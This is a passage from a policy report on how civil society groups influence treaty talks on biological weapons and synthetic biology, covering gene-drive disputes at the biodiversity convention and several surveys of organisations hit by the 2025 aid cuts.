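| An open group with experts from outside government | Governments nominate members of both permanent bodies; temporary groups may include outsiders | Rules on the committee's composition agreed |
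| Freedom to choose topics between review conferences | The annual meeting may assign topics within set themes | Paragraph on the review group's topics agreed; powers of the annual meeting disputed |
| A scientific officer in the support unit | Three new full-time posts | Number of new posts left blank in February |
| A chair with scientific credibility | A chair with strong expertise | Most of the paragraph agreed |

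The close match is poor evidence of influence. Japan, Australia and New Zealand had proposed an annual review in 2011, and Switzerland called for new arrangements in 2014. The joint statement noted that governments were close to consensus on the need for an annual process. Outsiders probably helped to keep the idea under discussion after the 2016 review conference failed to agree on a programme of work, and they taught some of the diplomats who later negotiated it, but neither contribution would be visible in a draft.

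The draft is weakest on the outsiders' request for non-governmental expertise. Members would serve as independent individuals, but an expert whose government disliked her views might never be nominated. The October draft also says the mechanism's findings "may" appear online, so the public would have no right to read them. A United Nations transcript shows that by August the chair was reading out wording under which the review conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism. If that decision required consensus, one government could end it.

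The influence of outsiders' work is clearer elsewhere in the draft. Scientists at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University, working with a network of science academies, wrote the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The October draft "welcomed" the guidelines as a useful model. By August the wording had been weakened to "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note", the United States wanted to delete the sentence, and China said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The scientists got their guidelines into the negotiation, but the reference may have survived because China supported it.

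Meetings held alongside the negotiations gave outsiders another way to reach delegates. UNODA listed 12 for the August session, and non-governmental organisations, counting a university centre, organised or helped to organise five of them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worked with Panama and Peru on a briefing about mirror life. The speakers included a diplomat from each country, one of whom had helped to lead the Working Group's discussions on science and the other its discussions on transparency. According to the programme, both the science mechanism and countries' annual transparency reports could cover mirror life. For outsiders without a seat in the small groups, an hour and a half with those diplomats was probably more useful than another formal statement.

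### Work that doesn't wait for the treaty

Some organisations are acting without waiting for governments to agree. NTI proposed an international forum on AI and the life sciences in a 2023 report, and began convening the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024. There, AI developers, biologists, security specialists and policymakers discuss safeguards, such as restricting access to AI tools that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The forum doesn't need consensus among the treaty's 189 parties, so it can start work on a new risk within months, but it can't oblige anyone to adopt its advice.

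Screening of synthetic DNA has gone further because companies can do it without a treaty. Software compares each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the material. Manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. Two non-profits, SecureDNA and IBBIS, now offer free screening tools. SecureDNA encrypts orders so that customers' designs stay private. NTI helped to establish IBBIS, which became independent in 2024.

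Research that Microsoft scientists and their partners published in *Science* in October 2025 shows both the value of this work and the problem with it. They found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The software's developers wrote a patch without having to wait for a treaty. It greatly improved detection but still missed about 3 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The researchers withheld some data because it could help an attacker, and asked IBBIS to decide who may see it. This means a small non-profit controls access to information that a government might otherwise have classified.

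NTI argues that governments are legally responsible for carrying out the treaty but should not work in isolation. On this view, organisations like NTI supplement governments. That is a fair description when a government turns their methods into a rule, as the United States did in 2024 when it told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. When a public rule is missing or in doubt, voluntary screening takes its place, and a company that refuses to take part risks little more than its reputation.

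The non-profits answer to their boards and donors, and the manufacturers to their owners. If a company wrongly refuses a biologist's order, the biologist may have nobody else to appeal to, which could be a serious problem in a country with few suppliers. Governments can question these organisations in Geneva but can't give them instructions. An IBBIS representative spoke there in August at an event organised by UNIDIR and the treaty's support unit. Asking the organisations to publish the names of their funders, their rules for access to hazardous data and the number of orders refused would be a modest start, and would cost much less than an inspectorate.

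Governments have no scientific body of their own to advise them on frontier AI. On 20 August the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, brought in staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to explain what their systems can do in biology. The fourth speaker, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, was the only one who didn't work for a developer. The session lasted 45 minutes and ended just before the day's negotiations began. If governments adopt the science mechanism in 2027, they will have their own experts to check what such speakers tell them. Until then, much of what a small delegation hears about the biological risks of AI may come from its developers.

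## Synthetic biology: rival groups in the biodiversity treaty

Outside experts at the biological weapons talks mostly agree that the treaty needs strengthening, but organised groups at the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) have disagreed for years about synthetic biology. Some want governments to impose strict controls before anyone releases an engineered organism, and others want governments to help more countries develop such organisms. Governments are divided along similar lines.

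The convention aims to conserve biodiversity, ensure it is used sustainably, and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. Synthetic biology affects all three aims. A microbe designed to break down waste could spread beyond the site where a company uses it. A firm can also use a DNA sequence from a database to make a plant's valuable compound in yeast, which may leave the plant's home country with no share of the benefits and its farmers with fewer customers. The convention already requires its 196 parties to control the risks of modified organisms, and the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement under it, covers their movement across borders. The United States, home to many of the leading companies, has never ratified the convention.

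### How a gene drive spreads

The fiercest arguments have been about gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population. An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half of its offspring. In the most common type of gene drive, the inserted DNA encodes an enzyme that cuts DNA. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the matching chromosome where the drive is missing, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive, and the copying repeats in the cells that produce their own eggs or sperm.

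Let *p* be the share of gene copies in a population that carry the drive, and *c* the chance that the drive copies itself successfully in an animal that inherited it from one parent. If the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is:

p′ = p × [1 + c × (1 − p)]

With ordinary inheritance, *c* is zero and the share stays the same. With perfect copying, a drive that starts at 1 percent reaches about 15 percent after four generations, 47 percent after six and 99 percent after nine. Real drives usually do worse, because carriers may have fewer offspring and some animals develop mutations that prevent cutting.

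A gene drive can spread even if it harms the species. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations, using a drive that makes females sterile. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so a delay in using drives could lead to many deaths. But a drive released in one country may spread to another that never agreed to it, and nobody has a proven way to recall it.

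### Who wants what, and who pays

ETC Group, a small campaign organisation based in Canada, and Third World Network, based in Malaysia, want governments to take precautions, scan regularly for new developments and assess them before companies bring products to market. A ministry that can't evaluate an engineered organism has to rely on what the developer tells it. In *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), Third World Network asks governments to focus their help for developing countries on assessment and regulation, including rules on who pays for damage.

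Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes to use gene drives against mosquitoes in Africa, counts as civil society only if the term includes academics. It and the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports such work, want regulators to assess each application separately. The network's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) gives examples from conservation, such as making endangered black-footed ferrets resistant to disease, but describes gene drives against invasive species as "still largely at proof-of-concept stage".

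Both coalitions want assessment and more expertise in poorer countries. They disagree mainly about what governments should do before there is an application to assess. Regular scanning could reveal a problem that no single application would, such as the combined effect of several releases or the loss of a market for small farmers. With case-by-case assessment, regulators know which organism they are judging, where it will live and what it is for. A general review of gene drives has to cover both a mosquito that spreads malaria and a rat on a remote island, and its warnings may not fit either well.

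Indigenous representatives want communities to have a right to consent and experts to study social as well as ecological effects. They work mainly through the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB). Their organisations fit a broad definition of civil society, but many Indigenous representatives object to being treated as one more stakeholder, because Indigenous peoples have rights over land and traditional knowledge. The treaty's documents list them separately.

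Target Malaria discloses that its core funding comes from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Gates Foundation also paid $1.6 million to Emerging Ag, a communications firm that coordinated supporters of gene drive research. ETC Group and Third World Network depend mainly on grants from foundations and development organisations, but comparable totals for these grants are hard to find. Even with full accounts, comparing budgets would be misleading, because a research consortium spends most of its money on laboratories and field sites, while a campaign group can spend most of its money on campaigning.

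### From a call for precaution to regular scanning

ETC Group (December 2016) wrote that civil society had first asked the convention for precaution and regulation almost seven years earlier. In May 2010, while the treaty's scientific advisory body was meeting in Nairobi, a team led by the American biologist Craig Venter announced the first bacterium controlled by a synthetic genome. That October, governments invited submissions on synthetic biology and asked for a precautionary approach to releasing synthetic life into the environment. *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026), an overview from the European Biosafety Association (EBSA), starts with this invitation. The campaigners probably deserve some credit for getting the subject onto the agenda so early, although Venter's announcement would have brought it to governments' attention anyway.

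By the 2016 conference in Cancún, Mexico, the campaign had moved on to gene drives. More than 160 organisations asked for a moratorium. Governments did not adopt one, but they agreed to examine whether companies could use digital DNA sequences to avoid sharing benefits, which ETC Group welcomed. They also agreed on a definition of synthetic biology, which begins "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology". The definition is broad enough to include most new genetic engineering. This suits groups that want wide oversight but makes it difficult to decide what an expert group should study.

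A year later, campaigners published emails, obtained from an American university under a public records law, showing that Emerging Ag had recruited and briefed scientists and officials to contribute to the treaty's online discussion of synthetic biology. This broke no rule, and campaign groups also coordinate contributions to open forums. But other participants could not see that a firm with a large foundation grant was organising some of the contributions that looked like independent expert opinion.

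At the next conference, held in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2018, governments adopted a procedure for handling conflicts of interest in expert groups. The timing makes it plausible that the emails helped, though governments had other reasons to want such a procedure. It was still in use in 2026, when it led the experts who met in Montreal to declare their patents and employers.

Governments again rejected a moratorium on gene drives in 2018 but set conditions for releasing them. Before a release, a country should assess the risks case by case and have measures in place to manage them. Where appropriate, it should also seek the consent, or the "approval and involvement", of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. ETC Group could cite new restrictions, Target Malaria a route for continuing its research, and Indigenous representatives a reference to consent, although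 one with several qualifications.

The campaigners' most substantial success came from a different part of the 2018 decision. According to Third World Network, governments agreed that broad and regular scanning, monitoring and assessment of new technology was necessary, and in Montreal in 2022 they set up a process to do it. An expert group then assessed five priority topics, including AI in synthetic biology, gene drives, self-limiting insects and self-spreading vaccines for wildlife. Third World Network's *Synthetic Biology and Risk Assessment at CBD COP16* (2024) treats this process as a commitment to careful governance. Supporters of gene drive research saw a risk that it would become a second review of products that national regulators would assess anyway.

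### One decision in Cali, two reactions

At the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, governments shifted their emphasis towards helping countries gain expertise and technology. They ordered an action plan for this and set up a new expert group, but did not guarantee that regular horizon scanning would continue. Third World Network called the decision hollow, while the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research described the results on synthetic biology as positive. The Outreach Network also welcomed new voluntary guidance that endorses assessing the risks of gene drive organisms case by case.

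Both organisations had access to the conference, and the decision was the same for both. If a survey had asked them to rate their own influence, as Tallberg and colleagues asked other organisations to do, one might well have given itself a high score and the other a low one. The average of the two scores would be a poor measure of how much influence civil society had.

The same division appeared in October 2025 at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), where non-governmental organisations vote alongside governments. Members rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The Outreach Network welcomed the result. The rival groups could also compete through their votes at the congress, but they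 still did not reach a common position.

The biodiversity treaty's new expert group met in Montreal in May 2026 and struggled with the breadth of its subject. The CBD (2026) reported that the experts found it unclear which applications counted as synthetic biology, ten years after governments had agreed on a definition. Current organisms also resembled the living modified organisms that the Cartagena Protocol already covers. This similarity supports the case of governments that consider a separate programme on synthetic biology unnecessary. Campaigners can reply that the uncertainty is a reason to keep examining the field, especially as the experts had time for only one of their five topics.

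### What happened to the groups' proposals in Nairobi

Governments discussed the results in Nairobi from 27 July to 1 August 2026. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* emphasises how often delegates defended case-by-case, science-based assessment, but also mentions continued disagreement over precaution and horizon scanning. Third World Network complained that "commercial and vested interests" kept making unverified claims about benefits, and stressed that governments had not resolved their main differences. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's less partisan *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) confirms that governments left several recommendations to the October conference with much of the text still in brackets, meaning it was not yet agreed.

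The clearest change during the week was in which technologies experts would study next. The pre-meeting draft would have created another expert group and continued work in five areas: conservation, artificial cells and genomes, AI and computational biology, cleaning up pollution and waste, and engineering communities of microbes. Third World Network wanted experts to assess all five. In amendments dated 22 July, IIFB (2026) proposed a sixth area, the "social, economic and cultural impacts" on Indigenous peoples and local communities.

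By 1 August, three of the five areas had been dropped. The Convention on Biological Diversity's recommendation kept AI and conservation in brackets, alongside a new option, developing methods to assess impacts. It did not list IIFB's sixth area, and an alternative paragraph said that no new expert group was necessary. However, the bracketed instructions for the possible group told it to consider economic, social, cultural, religious and ethical effects. IIFB may have helped to keep these considerations in the text, but the instructions did not single out Indigenous peoples and would be dropped if governments decided against a group.

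The other main requests had mixed results:

| Request | Main supporters | Position on 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular scanning for new technology | Third World Network | Several passages, all in brackets |
| A precautionary approach | ETC Group and Third World Network | Agreed as a principle of the action plan; disputed in the main decision |
| Case-by-case, science-based assessment | Target Malaria and the Outreach Network | Agreed as a principle of the action plan |
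| Adopt the action plan | Outreach Network | Disputed: governments might "adopt" it or only "take note" of it |
| Concentrate the plan on regulation | Third World Network | A list of actions on regulation, all in brackets |
| Consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities | Indigenous representatives | Agreed as a principle of the plan, subject to national circumstances |

The plan's guiding principles listed precaution, case-by-case assessment and consent on three separate lines, all without brackets. Governments could accept all three because the plan is voluntary and leaves each country to reconcile them. The main decision would put more direct pressure on governments, and they could not agree whether it should "remind" or "urge" them to be precautionary, or whether to add the words "and science-based".

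Two qualifications weakened the line on consent. Countries would apply it "in accordance with national priorities and circumstances", and under a footnote, the term also covered "approval and involvement". A government could therefore consult a village without giving it the power to refuse. Even if villages could refuse, mosquitoes could carry a gene drive from a village that had agreed to one that had not. Researchers would have to get consent across a very large area or accept that some affected people would never be asked.

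Governments agreed to note synthetic biology's "current and potential benefits" for their biodiversity targets, which the Outreach Network had wanted them to recognise. But they added that the expert group's examples were illustrative and did not come from an assessment. This qualification weakened an argument in the Outreach Network's position paper, which had cited the experts in support of "vast, cross-cutting benefits". It also addressed Third World Network's complaint about unverified claims, although any cautious government could have asked for it on its own.

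Third World Network had less success with its request for rules on liability. The action plan lists dozens of possible activities, from scholarships to laboratory equipment, but none on paying for damage. The organisation also wanted conflict-of-interest rules for consultants, who can influence a document before experts or governments see it. The draft extended the 2018 procedure to the possible new expert group but not to consultants.

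The capacity plan was less controversial in a companion body that deals with implementing the treaty. The CBD's second recommendation, also from August, only invited governments, Indigenous peoples, women's and youth organisations and others to use the plan. Because the plan is voluntary, this invitation places very little burden on governments.

Even the parts that governments might agree on depended on funding. The secretariat was to support the participation of Indigenous peoples, women, young people and academics, and to convene any expert meeting, only "subject to the availability of resources". The same condition applied to a review of all the treaty's work on synthetic biology since 2010, one of the few new tasks without brackets. Governments would not consider that review until they prepared for their nineteenth conference, which would take place in 2030 on the usual timetable, so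 a group that wanted to follow it from start to finish would need about four years of funding.

### The decision in Yerevan

The October 2026 conference in Yerevan adopted a decision on synthetic biology. CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists it among nearly 50 decisions but does not describe its contents. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments approved all the major texts, and it has sections on finance, digital DNA sequences and marine life, but none on synthetic biology. Governments must therefore have agreed on how to handle the disputed wording from Nairobi, but neither account shows which side gained.

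The choice about a new expert group matters most. Without one, civil society groups would lose a place where some of them sit beside government experts and help write the conclusions. If governments created a group but limited it to AI, campaigners would keep that access but lose the wider review they had wanted. The choice between "adopts" and "takes note of" affects the Outreach Network more, because a plan governments have adopted is easier to present to a donor.

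After difficult negotiations, governments at the conference also agreed on how a new permanent body on Indigenous peoples and local communities will operate. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, "warmly" welcomed the decision. The body gives Indigenous representatives a regular place to raise the issue of consent, even if the decision on synthetic biology includes little about it. They will still have to pay for their travel, and Carbon Brief describes delegates in Yerevan worrying about falling aid and a 27 percent drop in one major source of environmental funding.

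### Influence when groups cancel one another out

Suppose one coalition persuades a friendly government to add a sentence on regular scanning, and the other coalition persuades a different government to have it removed. Both have influenced the negotiation, but a comparison of only the first and last drafts would show no effect. Process tracing can reveal some of this influence if the intermediate drafts are public and show who proposed what. The August recommendation shows the disputed words but does not name the governments that proposed them.

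Rival influence also makes the effect of a funding cut harder to predict. If both coalitions lost a third of their money, the text might hardly change, because each would face a weaker opponent. If only one lost it, the text could shift towards the other without either becoming more persuasive. Total spending on civil society would therefore be a poor guide to the outcome, and a donor that supports only one side also affects the balance between them.

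Governments have their own reasons for taking sides. In 2018 African governments, many of them dealing with high rates of malaria, opposed a moratorium on gene drives, while Bolivia was among the countries that wanted one. An observer's wording needs a government's support to enter a draft, so each coalition tends to work with delegations that already sympathise with it. A coalition may give these delegations better arguments or timely wording without changing anyone's mind. The treaty's own decisions have included the request for regular scanning since 2018, though it may once have come only from outsiders.

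Some of the most important decisions about gene drives are made outside the treaty. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government ordered Target Malaria to stop all its work in the country. This order did more to halt the research there than anything governments had agreed under the convention. The consortium had recently released genetically modified mosquitoes in the country with the approval of national authorities, though the mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. Local groups had campaigned against the project for years, but they may not have caused the decision, because the government had its own political reasons for distrusting a foreign-funded project.

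## Surveys of organisations after the aid cuts of 2025

The fall in aid that worried delegates in Yerevan began largely with the new US administration's decision in January 2025 to freeze foreign aid for 90 days, including payments for work that organisations had already done. By March the administration had terminated about 86 percent of the awards made by USAID, the main American aid agency, and 41 percent of the State Department's. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) puts the value of the terminated awards at $80.5 billion. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, coordinates the coalition, a network of pro-democracy organisations.

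Programmes for democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding lost the largest share. The coalition estimates that the administration terminated 1,677 awards in this field, worth about $14 billion. That was 69 percent of all awards in the field, including 97 percent of USAID's and 51 percent of the State Department's. The category includes projects on technology and democracy, but the coalition gives no separate total for internet freedom. Jahangir (2025), in *100 Days of Trump*, thinks digital rights work probably lost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be a few percent of the $14 billion.

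According to the OECD (2026), aid from its donor countries fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports that American aid fell by 56.9 percent and accounted for three quarters of the decline. But 26 of the 34 donors gave less than the year before, so organisations that lost American grants were looking for new donors when most were cutting aid.

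### Why the totals differ

The $14 billion is the full value of awards that often ran for several years. American spending on democracy, rights and governance averaged $2.2 billion a year from 2020 to 2023, so the annual loss was much smaller than that. The government had also already paid out some of the money. The terminated USAID awards in this field were worth $13.2 billion on the list that the administration sent to Congress in March 2025, and the agency had already committed $8 billion of that. Some datasets did not specify whether an amount was the value of the contract, the sum committed or the sum paid.

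The lists also changed. The March list had 10 surviving USAID awards in the field, worth $23.8 million, while a New York Times count in June included 25, worth $427 million, probably because the administration had restored some awards in between. The coalition's count of 1,677 seems to mix the two sources, because it fits the newspaper's count for USAID (925 terminations) combined with the March list's count for the State Department.

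The figures also depend on what is counted. The coalition included work against human trafficking and support for young people's participation, which USAID's democracy bureau might have classified differently. EU SEE's *The Impact of the US Funding Freeze on Civil Society* (2025) refers to nearly $60 billion, which was the planned aid that the freeze had halted before the administration finished deciding what to terminate.

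According to the OECD, aid fell from $215.1 billion to $174.3 billion in current dollars, a drop of 19 percent, or 23.1 percent in real terms. Neither percentage separates out aid for civil society. Megatrends Afrika's *Debating Trump 2.0 and Implications for Africa* cites an OECD projection that aid for government and civil society would fall by 21 to 36 percent from 2023 to 2025, but this category includes public sector reform.

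### What organisations reported

Budget totals don't show what happened to the recipients. Several networks asked them, mostly between February and May 2025.

IFES, an American non-profit that supports elections, published the fullest account of its method. It sent 29 questions to about 740 civil society organisations in 70 countries, and 125 responded between 30 April and 14 May. The sample included think tanks and at least one group within a larger institution such as a university. IFES's *Assessing the Impact of Foreign Aid Rollbacks on Civil Society* (2025) reports that 98 respondents (78 percent) had lost part of their budget because of the American cuts, and 52 (42 percent) because of cuts by other governments. Of the 97 that estimated their loss from the American cuts, 39 percent (about 30 percent of all respondents) had lost half their budget or more.

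To cope, 86 of the organisations had reduced programmes or services, 51 had laid off staff and 47 had cut pay. Eleven had stopped operating. These numbers are consistent with the earlier budget example, in which an organisation cuts activities before permanent staff, but IFES did not ask what respondents had cut first.

For their *Survey on Impact of US Foreign Assistance Cuts on DRG Programming* (2025), International IDEA and the Global Democracy Coalition asked organisations how much of their budget had come from the United States, which projects had ended, how many staff they had lost and whether another donor had stepped in. They ran the survey from 9 to 23 May, circulated it by email and on LinkedIn, and received answers from 151 organisations. National non-profits were the largest group, but the sample extended beyond civil society to include media outlets, commercial contractors, intergovernmental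 bodies and one academic institution.

According to the coalition's final report, 86 organisations, or 85 percent of respondents, had lost American funding. Since 86 is only 57 percent of the full sample of 151, about 101 organisations must have answered that question. About 44 percent of the 86 had lost more than half their budget, which is about 38 organisations, or a quarter of the full sample. A summary box in the report mistakenly applies the 44 percent to all respondents.

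The report also says that 80 percent of respondents had suspended programmes, 65 percent had laid off staff and 56 percent were downsizing. It gives no counts for these figures, so they may also leave out organisations that skipped the questions.

The EU SEE network, an EU-funded consortium that monitors conditions for civil society in 86 countries, had published its results earlier, on 17 March. It distributed a survey through email lists and regional partners and received 54 responses. The questions covered budgets, areas of work, new obstacles and ways of adapting. The report gives the number of organisations directly affected by the freeze as 39 of 54 (72 percent) in one place and 35 of 52 (67 percent) in another. Of the 42 organisations whose losses it breaks down, 16 said the freeze had affected between a quarter and a half of their budget, which was the most common answer. Twelve respondents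 mentioned disruption to work on media freedom and digital rights.

Hivos' *New survey*, the press release for the EU SEE results, used the 67 percent figure and said the survey covered more than 50 countries. It did not mention that there were only 54 responses, roughly one per country.

In early 2025, CIVICUS surveyed its members and networks about how the cuts had affected their work, how many months they could keep operating, how they were adapting and what help they needed apart from money. The written summary in CIVICUS's *Understanding the impact of funding cuts and shaping our response* describes themes in the answers, such as relying on volunteers and looking for donors in other regions, but gives no sample size or percentages.

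### The two surveys of digital rights groups

Of the groups surveyed, digital rights organisations most resemble those that follow talks on AI and spyware, but the surveys of them are the least well documented. The Tech Global Institute found that 71 percent of digital rights organisations in what it calls Global Majority countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, had scaled back their programmes. Jahangir reports this figure without giving the number of respondents, and it is unclear whether the total used to calculate it includes organisations with no American funding.

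On 12 February, Kidiavai sent *Survey Assessing the Impact of U.S. Funding Cuts on Global South Organizations* to a Kenyan technology mailing list and asked readers to share the institute's survey through their own networks. All the questions were optional, and Kidiavai wrote that the institute would use the results for "advocacy efforts with donors".

CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, used its survey to help choose eleven of its past and present partners and grantees for emergency grants. Kalemera, in *CIPESA-Run ADRF Awards USD 140,000 to Eleven Digital Democracy Non-Profits*, reports that 92 percent of respondents had scaled back their programmes and one in three had cut staff. More than 90 percent were unsure whether they could keep operating beyond two months. American money had provided between 20 and 60 percent of their budgets.

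Kalemera does not say how many organisations answered. The 92 percent could mean 12 out of 13 or 120 out of 130, and 12 out of 13 would be a much weaker basis for a claim about a continent. Jahangir nevertheless describes it as the share of affected groups "in Africa". Jahangir also generalises from one grant recipient, which had lost over 60 percent of its team, to "some cases".

| Survey | When | Responses | How organisations were found | Main result | Base of the percentage |
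|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Global Institute | Open in February 2025 | Not reported | Open call, shared through networks | 71% scaled back programmes | Digital rights groups surveyed |
| EU SEE | Published 17 March 2025 | 54 | Network email lists and partners | 67% or 72% directly affected | All respondents (52 or 54) |
| CIPESA | By April 2025 | Not reported | CIPESA's own contacts | 92% reduced programmes | All respondents |
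| CIVICUS | Early 2025 | Not in the written summary | Members and networks | Themes only | None |
| IFES | 30 April–14 May 2025 | 125 | Invitations to about 740 groups | 78% lost budget to US cuts | All respondents |
| IFES | Same survey | 97 | Same | 39% lost half their budget or more | Those affected by US cuts |
| International IDEA and the Global Democracy Coalition | 9–23 May 2025 | 151 | Email and LinkedIn | 85% lost US funding | About 101 that answered |
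| International IDEA and the Global Democracy Coalition | Same survey | 86 | Same | About 44% lost more than half their budget | Those that lost US funding |

### Volunteers, closed organisations and missing baselines

None of these organisations drew a random sample. Groups decided whether to answer, and those in trouble had more reason to take the time. Some may also have hoped that a high number would persuade donors to help, and a director unsure whether the loss was 45 or 55 percent of the budget could honestly report 55.

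IFES's figures show how much the missing answers could matter. If none of the roughly 615 organisations that did not reply had lost American money, the affected share of those invited would be:

98 ÷ 740 = 13 percent

If all of them had lost some, it would be:

(98 + 615) ÷ 740 = 96 percent

Both extremes are implausible, because a cut of this size must have affected many of the groups that did not reply, but not all of them. The survey alone can't show where the true figure lies between the two, and most of the other surveys don't report enough information to do the same calculation.

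Missing responses from closed organisations bias the results in the opposite direction. Eleven groups told IFES that they had stopped operating, but many of the other invitations went to closed or unmonitored accounts, according to the coalition's report, which suggests that more groups had closed. The survey may therefore have missed the groups that lost the most, as well as those that lost nothing and saw no reason to answer.

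The surveys also came early. EU SEE collected its answers before the administration announced the final terminations, and the European cuts had barely begun. Phet Sayo of EngageMedia, a digital rights non-profit, told Jahangir that when Canada closed its aid agency, groups took nearly a year to feel the full effect, whereas the USAID cuts came overnight. In the IFES survey, 83 percent of all respondents expected American policy to reduce their budgets in 2026. Some early losses, however, may have been temporary. Two thirds of International IDEA's respondents said the US government had not fully repaid them for work done before the terminations, and courts later ordered some payments.

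Few of the surveys have a baseline from before the cuts. IFES asked organisations to recall what share of their earlier funding had come from each type of donor, but it had not asked them about layoffs or programmes in 2024. Civil society groups also lose grants and staff in ordinary years, so without earlier figures or a comparison group, the surveys depend on each respondent to judge what the aid cuts caused.

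The coalition argues that the similarity between its findings and IFES's strengthens confidence in both surveys. It does make a clerical error less likely, but both surveys relied on voluntary responses from the same field in the same month, so they could share the same bias. An organisation could have answered both, so the combined total of 276 respondents may count some groups twice.

The large losses are still believable, mainly because they are consistent with official records. The US government terminated almost all of USAID's awards for democracy and rights, so many of the groups that depended on them were bound to lose much of their income. The surveys are good evidence that such losses were widespread, but they don't reliably measure the share of civil society affected.

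### No question about going to meetings

The published results of these surveys don't show how many organisations stopped attending international meetings, or separate cuts to policy work from cuts to services such as shelters, training or legal aid. An organisation that "reduced programmes" may have closed a clinic, stopped sending someone to Geneva, or both. The surveys therefore can't establish that the aid cuts reduced civil society's presence in the talks on AI, spyware or biotechnology, though that seems likely.

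The IFES survey came closest to asking about participation in international governance. It asked what would happen locally as international non-governmental organisations withdrew, and one possible answer was that local groups would have less access to regional and global networks, including those that help to set standards. Respondents ranked this sixth of eight concerns, with an average score of 4.5 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for a loss of political space at home. A shortage of evidence for advocacy, which on the exchange theory would also reduce a group's access abroad, scored 5.2. Respondents were predicting effects on the community, not reporting what any organisation had stopped doing.

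Of the 102 IFES respondents that did advocacy, 79 percent had lost money, almost the same as the 78 percent for the whole sample. The comparison doesn't show whether groups that combined advocacy with services protected one at the expense of the other.

Other answers suggest that some organisations chose differently. Some of CIVICUS's respondents were concentrating on advocacy and policy work because it had a high impact for a low cost. Advocacy may cost little when it means writing to a ministry, but following a treaty negotiation is expensive. Respondents to IFES asked for help to attend international meetings, and CIVICUS's respondents wanted their voices amplified in global forums. These requests suggest an unmet need, though the same organisations might have made them before 2025.

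Interviews provide a little of the missing evidence. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA told Jahangir that the cuts were severely limiting African groups' ability to take part in lawmaking, and Sayo called it "an enormous burden" to ask civil society groups to travel. In EU SEE's report, a network member in Myanmar listed advocacy towards ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian governments, among the work that had lost grants. These are credible accounts from people who know the field, but they can't show what share of organisations was affected.

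A better survey could have asked each organisation how many intergovernmental meetings it had attended in 2024, how many it expected to attend in 2025, and whether money explained any difference. It could have asked separately about written submissions, which cost less, to distinguish organisations that were only travelling less from those that were also making fewer submissions.

### What later surveys add

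Accountability Lab, an international anti-corruption organisation, has repeated its survey with partners since the freeze began. *Survey results impact of the US governments stop work order* reports 568 respondents. A May 2025 round had 266, according to a newspaper article reposted on Magzter. Third-round results looked slightly better than before, but Accountability Lab warns in *Data for Collective Action* that this may be because some organisations had already closed.

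Accountability Lab's *New data on aid cuts* reports that by October the share of organisations at risk of closing had risen to 38 percent, from 28 percent in the previous round. The article on Magzter gave the May figure as a third, which would make the rise smaller. If different organisations answered each time, that could also explain part of the change.

In Accountability Lab's *One year on* (2026), participants said that experienced staff were leaving the sector and that organisations were moving from democracy, rights and accountability work to subjects that were easier to fund. Most surveys would count an organisation that changed its subject as surviving, but the effect on the forums it used to follow could be much the same as if it had closed.

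*Surveying the Aid Ecosystem* (2026), from the Global Food Institute at George Washington University, covers people who work in humanitarian and development aid, including staff of UN agencies and contractors. In its May 2026 results, nearly 80 percent of more than 130 respondents said their ability to maintain programmes was worsening. Yet 75 percent of local and national organisations said their relationships with new partners were improving, 50 percentage points more than among international aid agencies. This is some evidence that local and national organisations are adapting, although new partners do not necessarily bring new money.

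A survey in Ukraine has a better design. In March 2025 Chatham House and 11 Ukrainian partners sent questions to 7,000 registered civil society organisations and received 1,112 responses, 675 of them complete. The response rate was only 16 percent, but it is known, and researchers can compare the answers with those from other years, as Chatham House's *A squeeze on funding* does for 2026. The method would work for digital rights groups in Nairobi or Lima, but the results don't transfer easily to them because Ukrainian groups work in a country at war with unusually heavy donor involvement.

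### Groups that don't depend on aid

The surveys contain little information about organisations working on biosecurity or the safety of frontier AI. The subjects that IFES respondents could choose from included technology and democracy, climate and election observation, but not biosecurity or AI safety. Many of the better-known groups in these two fields depend on a few foundations, particularly Coefficient Giving, and receive little development aid. Applying the percentages for democracy groups to biosecurity and AI safety groups would therefore probably exaggerate their losses from the aid cuts.

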